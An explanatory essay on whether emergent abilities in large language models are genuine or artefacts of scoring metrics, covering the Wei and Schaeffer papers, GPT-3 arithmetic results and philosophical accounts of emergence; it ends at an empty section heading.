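# Are emergent abilities in language models real or an effect of how we measure and predict them?

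## What was claimed about emergent abilities, and how an ability is measured

An emergent ability of large language models is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it cannot be predicted from tests on the smaller models. The term got this meaning in 2022, when a group of researchers, most of them at Google, collected dozens of tasks on which models scored at chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. A year later, a group at Stanford replied that the jumps came mainly from how researchers had scored the tests. Both groups accept that large models can do things small ones cannot, but they disagree about whether something in the model changes at the jump or the model improves steadily in a way that the scores, and forecasts based on them, do not show. The answer matters to developers and governments because they would have no time to prepare for a dangerous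 ability that appeared without warning.

### Models, tokens and scale

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a digit. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. Of the four models in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how language models do sums, three have single tokens for numbers such as 147, while the fourth splits numbers into single digits.

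In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to each next token in a large body of text. If the model gives that token a probability p, its loss on the token is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Pre-training loss is the average loss per token over the text. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

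Loss falls with scale along a very regular curve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted power laws that relate a model's loss on unseen text to its parameters, its data and its compute. Such a fit is a scaling law, and in the basic form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it reads

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−α)

where C is any one of the three kinds of scale, L∞ is a floor below which loss does not fall, a is a constant and α is a small positive exponent. With α at 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the loss that remains above the floor. The law is a local empirical fit, with different slopes in different regimes, and no theorem guarantees that it continues.

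Users want a language model to translate, program or add, and few care about its loss. Researchers test for such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

### Scoring one wrong answer

The dispute is mainly about the scoring rule, or metric. Suppose a model is asked to add 347 and 285 and answers 622 instead of 632 because it failed to carry the 1 from the units column.

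Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, so if the right answer is 632, both 622 and 119 score 0. Token edit distance counts the tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to make the answer right. If each digit is a token, 622 is at distance 1 and 119 is at distance 3, so the closer answer gets a better score. The measure ignores the size of the numerical error, though, so 732 is also at distance 1 despite being wrong by 100. The distance also depends on how the developers split numbers into tokens. If a model writes each of these numbers as a single token, 622 and 119 are both at distance 1, so 622 gets no more credit than 119.

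Now turn the sum into a multiple-choice item with the options 622, 632, 642 and 732, and suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. Multiple-choice grade, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, define it, is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The model scores 0. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest:

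0.40² + (1 − 0.35)² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.615

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect answer scores 0, and spreading probability evenly over four options scores 0.75, which *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) treats as the score for random guessing. Some testers seem to divide the sum of squared errors by the number of options, which gives the same guess a score of 0.1875, so readers need to know which version a tester used to interpret a Brier score.

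Suppose a slightly larger model shifts 0.03 of probability from 622 to 632. The correct option, 632, now leads by 0.38 to 0.37. The multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, the largest change it can make, while the Brier score falls from 0.615 to 0.554. A benchmark result is an average over many items, so it jumps only if many of them change from wrong to right at about the same model scale.

### From GPT-3's sums to a list of emergent abilities

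The jump that later writers cite most often comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), although the paper was not about such jumps. In it, Brown, Mann and colleagues presented GPT-3, a family of eight OpenAI models, and tested what the models could do when given a handful of worked examples before the question and no further training, a method they named few-shot prompting. For three-digit addition, they generated 2,000 random problems, phrased them in plain English and counted an answer as correct only if it was exactly right.

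| Parameters | Correct (%) | Problems solved, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15 | 3 |
| 350 million | 0.45 | 9 |
| 760 million | 0.30 | 6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55 | 11 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75 | 15 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 | 18 |
| 13 billion | 8.40 | 168 |
| 175 billion | 80.4 | 1,608 |

The sixth-smallest model has fifty times as many parameters as the smallest but solved only fifteen more problems. Doubling the parameters from there added 150 correct answers, and the largest model solved about 80% of the problems. The family has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so these results don't show how performance changes across that range, where most of the improvement occurs.

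Memorization does not explain the result. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 addition problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers also looked like missed carries, which suggests that the model was calculating. Accuracy depended a good deal on the prompt. The largest model got 80% with fifty worked examples, 65.5% with one and 34.2% with none.

Two years later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) used the three-digit addition results in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* to argue that such models combine a highly predictable loss with specific abilities that nobody can predict. The group worked at the AI company Anthropic, and several of its members had co-written the GPT-3 paper. They gave two other examples. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under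 30% at all sizes below 6 billion parameters, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The other was programming, where the share of a Google model's programs that solved the set problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the preceding hundredfold increase in size.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear abruptly because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts. Performance on that task can change fast while the overall loss barely moves, much as the weather on a given day varies more than the seasonal average. This shows that the two are compatible, but it gives no reason to expect a jump on one task rather than another, and they conceded that it was unclear when and why the jumps happen. They worried that a harmful ability might appear as abruptly as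 a harmless one like addition.

A far larger collection of tasks, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench), was by then available. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers put together its 204 tasks. Performance rose smoothly with scale on most tasks, but on others it stayed near zero and then jumped, which the BIG-bench researchers described as "breakthrough" behaviour. They also devised a measure of it, which Schaeffer and colleagues later used to argue against the claim. The measure is the gap between the best and worst scores in a model family, divided by the typical change in score from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). It is negative if the best score comes from a smaller model than the worst. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, the gap is 80.25 points and the typical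 change is 0.25, which gives 321. Eight scores rising in equal steps would give 7. The measure is high when a curve is flat nearly everywhere and steep somewhere, but it ignores how far apart the tested models are in scale, so a family with a large jump between two model sizes can also score high.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon and gave the standard definition of an emergent ability, one that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. Their best-known figure has eight plots of score against training compute, covering five families of models. In each plot, scores stay around the level of random guessing and then rise. On a BIG-bench arithmetic task that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with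 two-digit multiplication, the rise begins at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Other plots cover unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and the MMLU benchmark.

One of the eight is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 failed the test at every size. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected that the network's design was to blame and proposed training a different kind. Google's PaLM, a later model with the same general design and 540 billion parameters, scored above chance. Greater scale had been enough, which GPT-3's developers had not expected.

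Wei and colleagues also listed the scale at which each ability appears. They put three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, the size at which GPT-3 solved 8.4% of the problems. An ability therefore counts as emergent once performance rises above chance, even if the model still fails most of the time.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Their lists contain 67 emergent tasks, 58 that improved smoothly, 45 that no model could do and 40 that fitted none of these groups. Two of the researchers agreed on every emergent label, but the group acknowledged that "near-random" is a matter of judgement. Researchers' judgements did differ. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that the BIG-bench researchers counted identifying the elements of the periodic table among the tasks with marked breakthroughs, whereas Wei and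 colleagues listed it among those that improved smoothly.

Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection that would later divide the field, warning that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". To test this, they plotted LaMDA's loss on the correct answer beside the usual score for six emergent BIG-bench tasks. The loss improved even at model sizes where the score was still near chance, so the small models were getting better in a way the score did not capture. On the tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at the point where the score began to rise sharply. They then rescored three such tasks with metrics that give credit for partly correct text, and the jump remained under all of them. They concluded that scoring without partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, where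 the model only has to choose an option. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because classification is also scored without partial credit, so a model can steadily assign more probability to the right option and get no credit until it ranks that option first.

They also did not present the thresholds as fixed. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Training models to write out their intermediate steps helped with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters or more. A later model, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 100% on the simple additions in *Modular Arithmetic*, while GPT-3 could hardly add at all at that size. A threshold in parameters therefore applies only to a particular family of models, trained and prompted in a particular way.

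The 2022 definition is still in use. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, reports that the 2022 paper has been cited more than 5,500 times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the definition to introduce emergent abilities and also presents the objection about metrics.

### Sharpness, unpredictability and other senses of the word

Read literally, the definition is too broad, because an ability that grows a little with each increase in scale is also absent from small models and present in large ones. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the rest of the paper relies on both. Schaeffer and colleagues called these two parts of the claim sharpness and unpredictability, and the names are still used. An ability is sharp if it goes from absent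 to present over a narrow range of scale, and unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen, from smaller models, the scale at which it appears.

Sharpness and unpredictability can each occur without the other. Water freezes sharply, but at a known temperature. An ability might improve gradually from a starting point that no one expected. So evidence against one part of the claim doesn't refute the other, and this is why the two sides in much of the later debate have been arguing about different things.

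Claims that an ability is unpredictable also vary in strength. Wei and colleagues claimed that an emergent ability cannot be predicted by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. The GPT-3 results on sums support this claim. Six scores below 1% don't indicate that a larger model will reach 80%, and even the seventh score, 8.4%, doesn't show how far the rise will go. But those six scores are not evidence for the much stronger claim that no method could have predicted the rise. Ganguli and colleagues described a different kind of unpredictability. Because a model accepts any text as input, it may have an ability that its developers never thought to test or forecast, and they discover it only when someone happens to type the right request.

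Many writers use "emergent" more loosely, for anything a model can do without being explicitly trained to do it. Wei and colleagues themselves called few-shot tasks unpredictable partly because developers do not explicitly include them in pre-training. Berti and colleagues found that the word is commonly used for every capability a model develops implicitly while learning to predict the next token. In this sense three-digit addition is emergent regardless of how performance changes with scale or which metric is used. Popular accounts went further. A *60 Minutes* voiceover, which CSET quotes as an exaggeration, described AI systems as "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have".

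The oldest usage of "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems, such as ant colonies, where the behaviour of the whole is hard to work out from its parts. Wei and colleagues drew on that tradition, through the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", for their general idea that quantitative changes in a system produce qualitative changes in its behaviour. CSET observes that everything a neural network learns is emergent by the complex-systems standard, since its designers specify only the network's structure and the training procedure. Philosophers use the word in other senses, which differ on whether the novelty lies in the system or in what an observer can know about it.

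## What it means for emergence to be ontological or epistemological

Chemistry was one of the main examples in early philosophical debates about emergence. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the British philosopher C. D. Broad defined a property of a whole as emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone or in other wholes. Later writers still start from this definition.

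A clock has no emergent properties by this test. Someone who has never seen one can work out how it will behave from its plan and from what springs and wheels do in other machines. Broad thought silver chloride was a more likely case of emergence. As far as chemists then knew, they could not predict its properties by studying silver, chlorine and their other compounds, so they had to examine a sample.

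Broad thought that silver chloride behaves regularly, and that its ingredients and structure completely determine its properties, even if those properties are emergent. To show that emergence does not depend on how much mathematics people can do, he imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and can see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If the properties of compounds are emergent, even the archangel cannot predict those of silver chloride without having observed a sample of it. Otherwise, the archangel can deduce nearly all of them. Broad thought smells would be an exception, because the archangel could predict what ammonia does to the nerves of the nose but not how it smells.

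An emergent property in this sense is unpredictable only until someone observes the first case. Broad held that a law connects the property to the parts, and that chemists who learn the law from one sample can use it to predict the next. He also conceded that any apparent emergence in physical behaviour might merely reflect poor knowledge of microscopic structure, or poor mathematics. This seems to have been true of much of chemistry. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Broad's view began to lose support shortly after he wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry eroded the boundaries between neighbouring sciences.

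### New causal powers or limits on knowledge

An earlier version of the encyclopedia's *Emergent Properties* sorts theories of emergence into epistemological and ontological ones. Epistemological emergence depends on what people can know. A property may be emergent in this sense because nobody could predict it from the parts, or because it belongs to a pattern that the basic science has no concepts for. For example, an economist who knew the position of every particle would still struggle to derive the principles of economics from physics.

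Ontological emergence is about what exists. The whole has a fundamentally new kind of property, with causal powers that the parts and their arrangement do not supply. Broad's theory is ontological, although his test is about deduction. The encyclopedia treats the archangel's failure to deduce the property as a consequence of its being new, not as what makes it emergent. Ontological emergence would therefore make prediction fail, but a failed prediction is only weak evidence of ontological emergence, because ordinary ignorance also makes predictions fail.

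*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) similarly distinguishes strong from weak emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, and that explaining it would take new fundamental laws of nature.

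Chalmers includes neural networks among his examples of systems whose higher-level properties can be deduced from the lower level, perhaps with great difficulty. In a 1990 note attached to the paper, he called emergence "a psychological property" because it depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to work out. On this account, the same behaviour could be emergent for one observer and obvious to another who is better at calculating.

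### A fully determined system that nobody can predict

A cellular automaton shows how behaviour can follow strictly from known rules and still surprise people. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together in steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. In John Conway's Game of Life, the best-known automaton, a live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

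In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau uses a starting pattern of five live cells called the R pentomino. In a three-by-three block, the live cells are the middle and right of the top row, the left and centre of the middle row, and the middle of the bottom row. On the first step, the centre cell dies because it has four live neighbours, and the two left-hand corners come alive because each has three. The other four live cells survive, so six are now alive.

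Anyone can continue in this way with pencil and paper. The pattern spreads, scatters debris and throws off gliders, which are small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. After 1,103 steps the growth stops, leaving a collection of fixed and blinking patterns in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau argues that the only way to find out whether the pattern would grow forever is to let the game run.

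In another automaton, which Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and live cells never die. A single live cell grows into a square 2t + 1 cells wide after t steps. We can therefore calculate, without drawing the grid, that it has 2,207², or 4,870,849, cells after 1,103 steps. Both automata are fully determined, but only Spreading Life has a formula that skips the intermediate steps. Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if someone with all the facts about the parts could derive it, but only by simulating the system step by step.

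### Four questions about an emergent ability

Someone who calls a language model's ability emergent may be answering any of these questions:

1. Do larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack?
2. Does the model itself change abruptly over a narrow range of scale?
3. Could an observer have predicted the ability, and the scale at which it appears?
4. Is the ability irreducible, so that nobody could deduce it even in principle from complete knowledge of the network's parts?

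The answers vary independently, as some simpler systems show. Each case in the table brings about something that was not there before.

| Case | Abrupt? | Foreseeable? | Irreducible in principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water freezing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uranium reaching critical mass | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spreading Life | No | Yes | No |
| 2-2 Life, described below | No | Only after watching it run | No |
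| Silver chloride, if Broad was right | Not at issue | Only after the first sample | Yes |

People learned the freezing point of water by measuring it, not by deducing it from the properties of water molecules, so they can forecast a system's behavior well without deriving it from the system's parts.

Uranium is a closer parallel to language models, because the change comes from adding more of the same material. Brando Miranda, who co-wrote the paper with Schaeffer and colleagues, used uranium in an interview about it as an example of emergence in physics, where something new becomes possible once there are enough atoms. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes 0.99 further splits on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/23,000 of its starting size over 1,000 rounds. If each causes 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. The average rises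 smoothly as the lump gets bigger, but the outcome changes abruptly when the average passes 1. This abrupt change is real, and physicists can forecast it from measurements on smaller amounts.

Gradual change can be surprising, too. In the automaton that Bedau calls 2-2 Life, a dead cell comes alive, and a live cell survives, only if exactly two of its neighbours are alive. Almost any starting pattern produces a disordered patch of live and dead cells that grows steadily until it covers the grid. If the required number is three instead of two, every starting pattern soon shrinks to a few small remnants. The rules don't make this difference obvious, and Bedau presents both results as laws that people discover by experiment.

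An abrupt change also doesn't have to bring a new ability, since a model could abruptly lose one as it grows. Broad's test doesn't depend on how fast a property appears, so an irreducible property might appear gradually or all at once. It might also be easy to forecast once someone had found the law that governs it.

Philosophers and language-model researchers use "new" differently. Broad compares a whole with its parts, while language-model researchers compare a large model with a small one, which is a complete network and not a part of the large one. No single artificial neuron can add three-digit numbers or do anything else that a benchmark tests, so every ability of every model is new compared with the parts. Bedau calls this nominal emergence and notes that even a circle meets the requirement, because it has a shape and the points that make it up do not. This kind of novelty cannot distinguish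 an ability that jumps from one that improves steadily, because both have it.

### Which question each side answers

Under the definition that Wei and colleagues gave in 2022, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the third is no, at least for predictions by extrapolation. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an introduction to their paper, emphasizes the new abilities. A claim of this kind is about what models can do at different sizes, and it is compatible with either an abrupt or a gradual change inside the model.

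Schaeffer and his co-authors hold the mirage view, that the reported jumps come from the metric and from too little test data, while the improvement itself is gradual and predictable. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author, told Nautilus that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". He added that strong claims of emergence have as much to do with how researchers measure as with what the models do. The opposing genuine-jump view is that at least some jumps reflect a real change in the model. Someone can hold this view and still think that a good enough method would forecast those jumps.

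In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss emergence in the looser sense, meaning abilities that nobody deliberately instilled, and infer that developers cannot reliably list a model's abilities before training it. They note that even this use of the word is disputed, because researchers can often trace an ability back to the training data afterwards. A model that produces plausible chess moves is less mysterious if it was trained on thousands of chess games. But an explanation found afterwards does not show that anyone could have predicted the ability, since the developers may not have known that the games were in the data, or how many a model needs.

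*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that claims of emergence should rest on evidence of a new internal organisation that lets us describe the system more simply, rather than on abruptness or surprise.

These differences affect what counts as evidence. Steady improvement on a metric counts against an abrupt change in the ability it measures. A successful forecast shows that an observer could have predicted the ability, but it doesn't rule out an abrupt change, because the forecaster may have predicted a jump.

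### Does anyone claim that abilities are irreducible?

Hardly anyone in the debate seems to make this claim. Berti and colleagues apply to language models the physicist Philip Anderson's condition that emergent properties cannot be understood simply by analysing single components. This condition is much weaker than Broad's test. Even a clock meets Anderson's condition, because understanding a clock requires knowing how its wheels fit together as well as examining each one.

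Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, comes closest. He writes that a description of each neuron's activity gives no satisfactory way, "in principle and even more so in practice", to deduce what the network has learned. But he also calls a trained network a deterministic system and compares it with Bedau's cellular automata, whose behaviour anyone can derive by running them. This suggests he is denying only that a short derivation exists.

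The stronger claim would be very hard to defend, because Broad's archangel could deduce both a language model's answers and the model itself. An answer is the result of arithmetic on the model's parameters and the input text. Anyone who has the parameters, the input, the exact rounding rules and any random numbers used to pick tokens can repeat the arithmetic and get the same answer. Training is also a computation, so the same person could derive the model from its starting parameters and training data.

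Carroll and Parola (2024) argue in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that if higher-level behaviour does not follow from a lower-level physical theory even in principle, that theory must be wrong or incomplete. For a language model, this would mean that the computer's output differed from the result of its own arithmetic. Chalmers's exception for consciousness does not apply here, because benchmarks score what a model writes and not what, if anything, it experiences.

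Networks are still hard to predict in practice. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion affected a network as much as replacing all its starting weights with new random values. To predict exactly how such a run will end, one would need to know the starting conditions in extraordinary detail.

In the language-model debate, calling emergence "ontological" usually means only that it is a feature of the model, regardless of who tests it or which metric they use. Freezing is ontological in this sense because water turns solid whether or not anyone measures it, but nobody concludes that ice has fundamentally new causal powers. Evidence of an abrupt change inside a model would support this ontological reading but not Broad's kind of emergence.

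"Epistemological" also changes its meaning when applied to language models. For the philosophers, an epistemologically emergent property is real, but our ability to predict or explain it is limited. The epistemological reading of language models covers this case, but it also covers the mirage view, on which the models' sudden change is not real. Bedau describes philosophers who treat apparent emergence as a misleading appearance to be explained away, and the mirage view is closer to their position.

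### Unpredictability as a fact about computation

Bedau's weak emergence is hard to classify as either ontological or epistemological. Chalmers's weak emergence depends on what someone expects, but Bedau's depends on which derivations are possible. If someone found a formula for the fate of the R pentomino, we would learn that its halt had never been weakly emergent. Bedau imagines a supercalculator that works many orders of magnitude faster than any person. It would give the answer almost at once, but it would still go through the 1,103 steps. The halt is therefore not emergent by Broad's test, because the supercalculator can deduce it, but it is emergent by Bedau's, because there is no shorter way to derive it.

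Mathematics gives this idea some support. Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can form a universal computer, able to run any program. A general method for deciding which patterns eventually stop growing would therefore also decide which programs halt, and no general method can do that. However, this result does not rule out a short derivation for a particular pattern. Carroll and Parola object that when a derivation seems impossible, people may just not have found it yet. Bedau himself accepts that there is no sharp boundary, since some properties can be derived without simulation in principle but not in practice.

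Reference works classify weak emergence differently. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts Bedau's version under epistemological emergence. The current entry treats weak emergence in general as ontological, because the higher-level things are real and distinct from their parts even though they bring no fundamentally new powers. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, lists Broad's test and prediction only by simulation among the "epistemic criteria" that philosophers have used to define a kind of independence in the world.

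According to Bedau, emergence is merely epistemological in some cases and ontological in others. Suppose a disorderly mass of cells in the Game of Life happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation is the history of each cell involved, and Bedau calls this emergence merely epistemological. Now suppose the gliders come from a glider gun, a pattern that emits them at regular intervals. Many different arrangements of cells could form a gun that produces the same stream, so the explanation in terms of the gun doesn't depend on the exact arrangement of cells. Bedau therefore takes it to describe an objective structure and calls this emergence ontological.

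Training a language model resembles running an automaton because developers repeatedly apply the same procedure to a very large number of parameters. If training models were the only way to learn at what scale they begin to add numbers, the unpredictability would be a fact about training, and even a perfect forecaster could not predict that scale in advance. The GPT-3 results show only that one shortcut, extrapolation, fails, and researchers have since tried others.

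An ability could be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense even if developers could predict how large a model would need to be to have it, because Bedau does not count generalisations from experience as derivations. People who have watched 2-2 Life can predict that the patch of cells will keep spreading, but they still have to run the automaton to find out which cells will be alive. Scaling laws, which researchers fit to measured losses, are generalisations of the same kind.

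## The case that the jumps come from the choice of metric

The mirage view starts from the smooth fall of loss as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a model's chance of getting each token right improves just as smoothly. They say this steady improvement looks like a jump when researchers choose metrics that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. They say the apparent jump can also come from using too few test questions to measure how well small models do, and from evaluating too few large models. Their evidence is a short derivation and three sets of tests.

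### From a smooth loss to a jump in accuracy

Suppose that the average loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues use this scaling law as an illustration and say that their argument does not need this particular curve. Because the loss on a token is −ln p, the probability of the right token is

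p = exp(−L) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As N grows, L shrinks towards 0 and p rises towards 1. Now suppose that the correct answer has k tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of how it does on the others. The chance of getting all k right is

exact match ≈ p^k

and the expected number of wrong tokens is

token edit distance ≈ k(1 − p)

The real edit distance is somewhat higher, because models sometimes write too many or too few tokens. For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give these scores:

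| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, the number of wrong tokens falls by 1 each time, but exact match rises by 14 points and then by 42.

Researchers usually plot scores against model size, so a numerical example using model size is also useful. Let α be −0.5, so ten times as many parameters divide the loss by about 3.2, and let the smallest model get each token right 10% of the time.

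| Size, relative to the smallest model | Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 3% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 32% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 69% | 0.35 |

The number of wrong tokens falls most over the first tenfold increase, when exact match hardly changes. Judged by exact match alone, the two smallest models would seem about equally bad.

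In this model, longer answers delay the rise in exact match but do not make it steeper. With α at −0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to get a five-token answer right as often as a one-token answer. On a logarithmic size axis, the five-token curve is the one-token curve moved to the right. The one-token curve also has a long flat start, but it may lie at sizes so small that nobody tests them. The steepness depends on α, which sets how fast the loss on the task falls. Requiring more tokens to be right can therefore hide early progress, but it cannot make a slow improvement arbitrarily sudden.

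Multiple-choice grade can distort gradual improvement more severely, because the score on each item flips from 0 to 1 at once. But the average jumps only if many items flip at about the same model size, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that they do.

The formula for exact match also assumes that the model's errors on different tokens are unrelated and equally likely. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true, but defend the formula as an approximation that gives curves of the right general shape. These departures still matter, and they can make the real exact-match score higher or lower than the formula predicts.

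Errors may cluster in the same answers. A model could get 90% of its sums entirely right and every token wrong in the rest. Its per-token accuracy p would be 0.9 and its average number of wrong tokens 0.5, the same as if errors were independent, but its exact-match score would be 90% instead of 59%. In this extreme case exact match equals p, so a jump in exact match would also be a jump in p, not a distortion added by the metric.

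Some tokens may also be much harder than others, so a gradual improvement in edit distance can hide a sudden gain on one token. Suppose a model gets each of four tokens in a five-token answer right 95% of the time, but gets the fifth, which depends on a carry, right only 10% of the time. Its exact-match score is 8%. If a slightly larger model gets the fifth token right 90% of the time, exact match rises to 73%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls only from 1.1 to 0.3. The larger model is abruptly better at the fifth token, but edit distance averages that gain with the four tokens that the smaller model could already produce.

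### How a small test turns a low score into zero

A test with n questions can measure accuracy only in steps of 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to estimating how often a coin lands heads. After one flip, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, and after two, it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

This limit is a serious problem for exact match, which pushes low scores close to zero. Under the formula, a model that gets each of five tokens right 20% of the time gives a fully correct answer once in 3,125 attempts, and a model that gets each right 30% of the time does so once in 412. On a test of 100 questions, the weaker model has a 97% chance of scoring zero, and the stronger one has a 78% chance. Both would probably appear unable to do the task, although the stronger model is more than seven times as likely to solve a problem. If the tokens are digits, both are far better than random guessing,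 which succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

The same 100 answers are enough to separate the models by edit distance. They contain 500 tokens. The weaker model should get about 100 of them right and the stronger model about 150. To see the difference with exact match, the testers could ask 10,000 questions and expect about 3 correct answers from the weaker model and 24 from the stronger.

This part of the argument is mainly about unpredictability, because nobody can extrapolate from a row of zeros, while small, rising scores at least show a trend. It doesn't explain GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, where even the smallest models solved a few problems.

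### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored and retested

In an interview, Miranda recalled that Schaeffer and colleagues first plotted the curves from their mathematical model and then checked whether a real language model reproduced them. They chose GPT-3 because it was the prominent example and anyone could send it questions. At the time, OpenAI offered the public four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The team tested the models on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

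Schaeffer and colleagues made three predictions:

- A metric with partial credit would show smooth improvement.
- A larger test would show that small models score above chance even on exact match.
- Longer answers would lower exact match roughly geometrically, so that each extra token multiplies the score by about the same fraction, and would worsen edit distance by a roughly constant amount per token.

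They reported that all three predictions held. The models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits when scored by exact match. The same answers showed steady improvement when scored by token edit distance, so the difference can only come from the scoring. When the researchers generated more problems, every model beat chance on both tasks.

Berti and colleagues point out that several of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues judged by eye that the data matched their mathematical model, without error bounds or a statistical test. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph of the larger test, where a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much room as a rise from 10% to 100%. The exact-match scores on longer answers still go from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model, which Berti and colleagues consider a significant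 jump by any standard.

The logarithmic axis is a reasonable choice for checking whether small models' scores follow the formula, since the formula predicts scores that differ by factors of ten or a hundred. But Berti and colleagues are right that the larger test did not remove the jump. It showed that exact match was already rising before the jump. This weakens the claim of unpredictability, but the exact-match curve is just as sharp as before, and only the change of metric addresses that sharpness.

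The test includes only four models, which is a bigger problem. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the results cannot show whether edit distance improved steadily across that gap or mostly at one size within it. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models among the causes of apparent jumps, but sparse sampling can also make an abrupt change look gradual.

GPT-3's original scores on three-digit addition cover eight model sizes and allow a rough check. If exact match is p^k, then −ln(exact match) is k times the loss per token, so we can calculate the percentage by which the loss on these sums would have to fall without knowing k. Between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a fiftyfold increase, accuracy rose from 0.15% to 0.90%, which implies that the loss fell by about 28%. Over the next doubling, to 13 billion, accuracy rose to 8.4%, which implies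 a fall of about 47%, and no single power law fits both falls. For a three-digit answer, the implied success rate per digit is 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion.

Exact match therefore exaggerates the jump in three-digit addition, but on these figures it did not create the jump, because the success rate per digit also starts to climb much faster at about 6.7 billion parameters. The calculation is crude, because the small models' scores rest on a handful of correct answers, some of which may be lucky guesses, and the digits of a sum are not independent. Still, it uses the mirage view's own formula and does not recover a smooth curve from the data.

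### Does a nearly right sum show partial skill?

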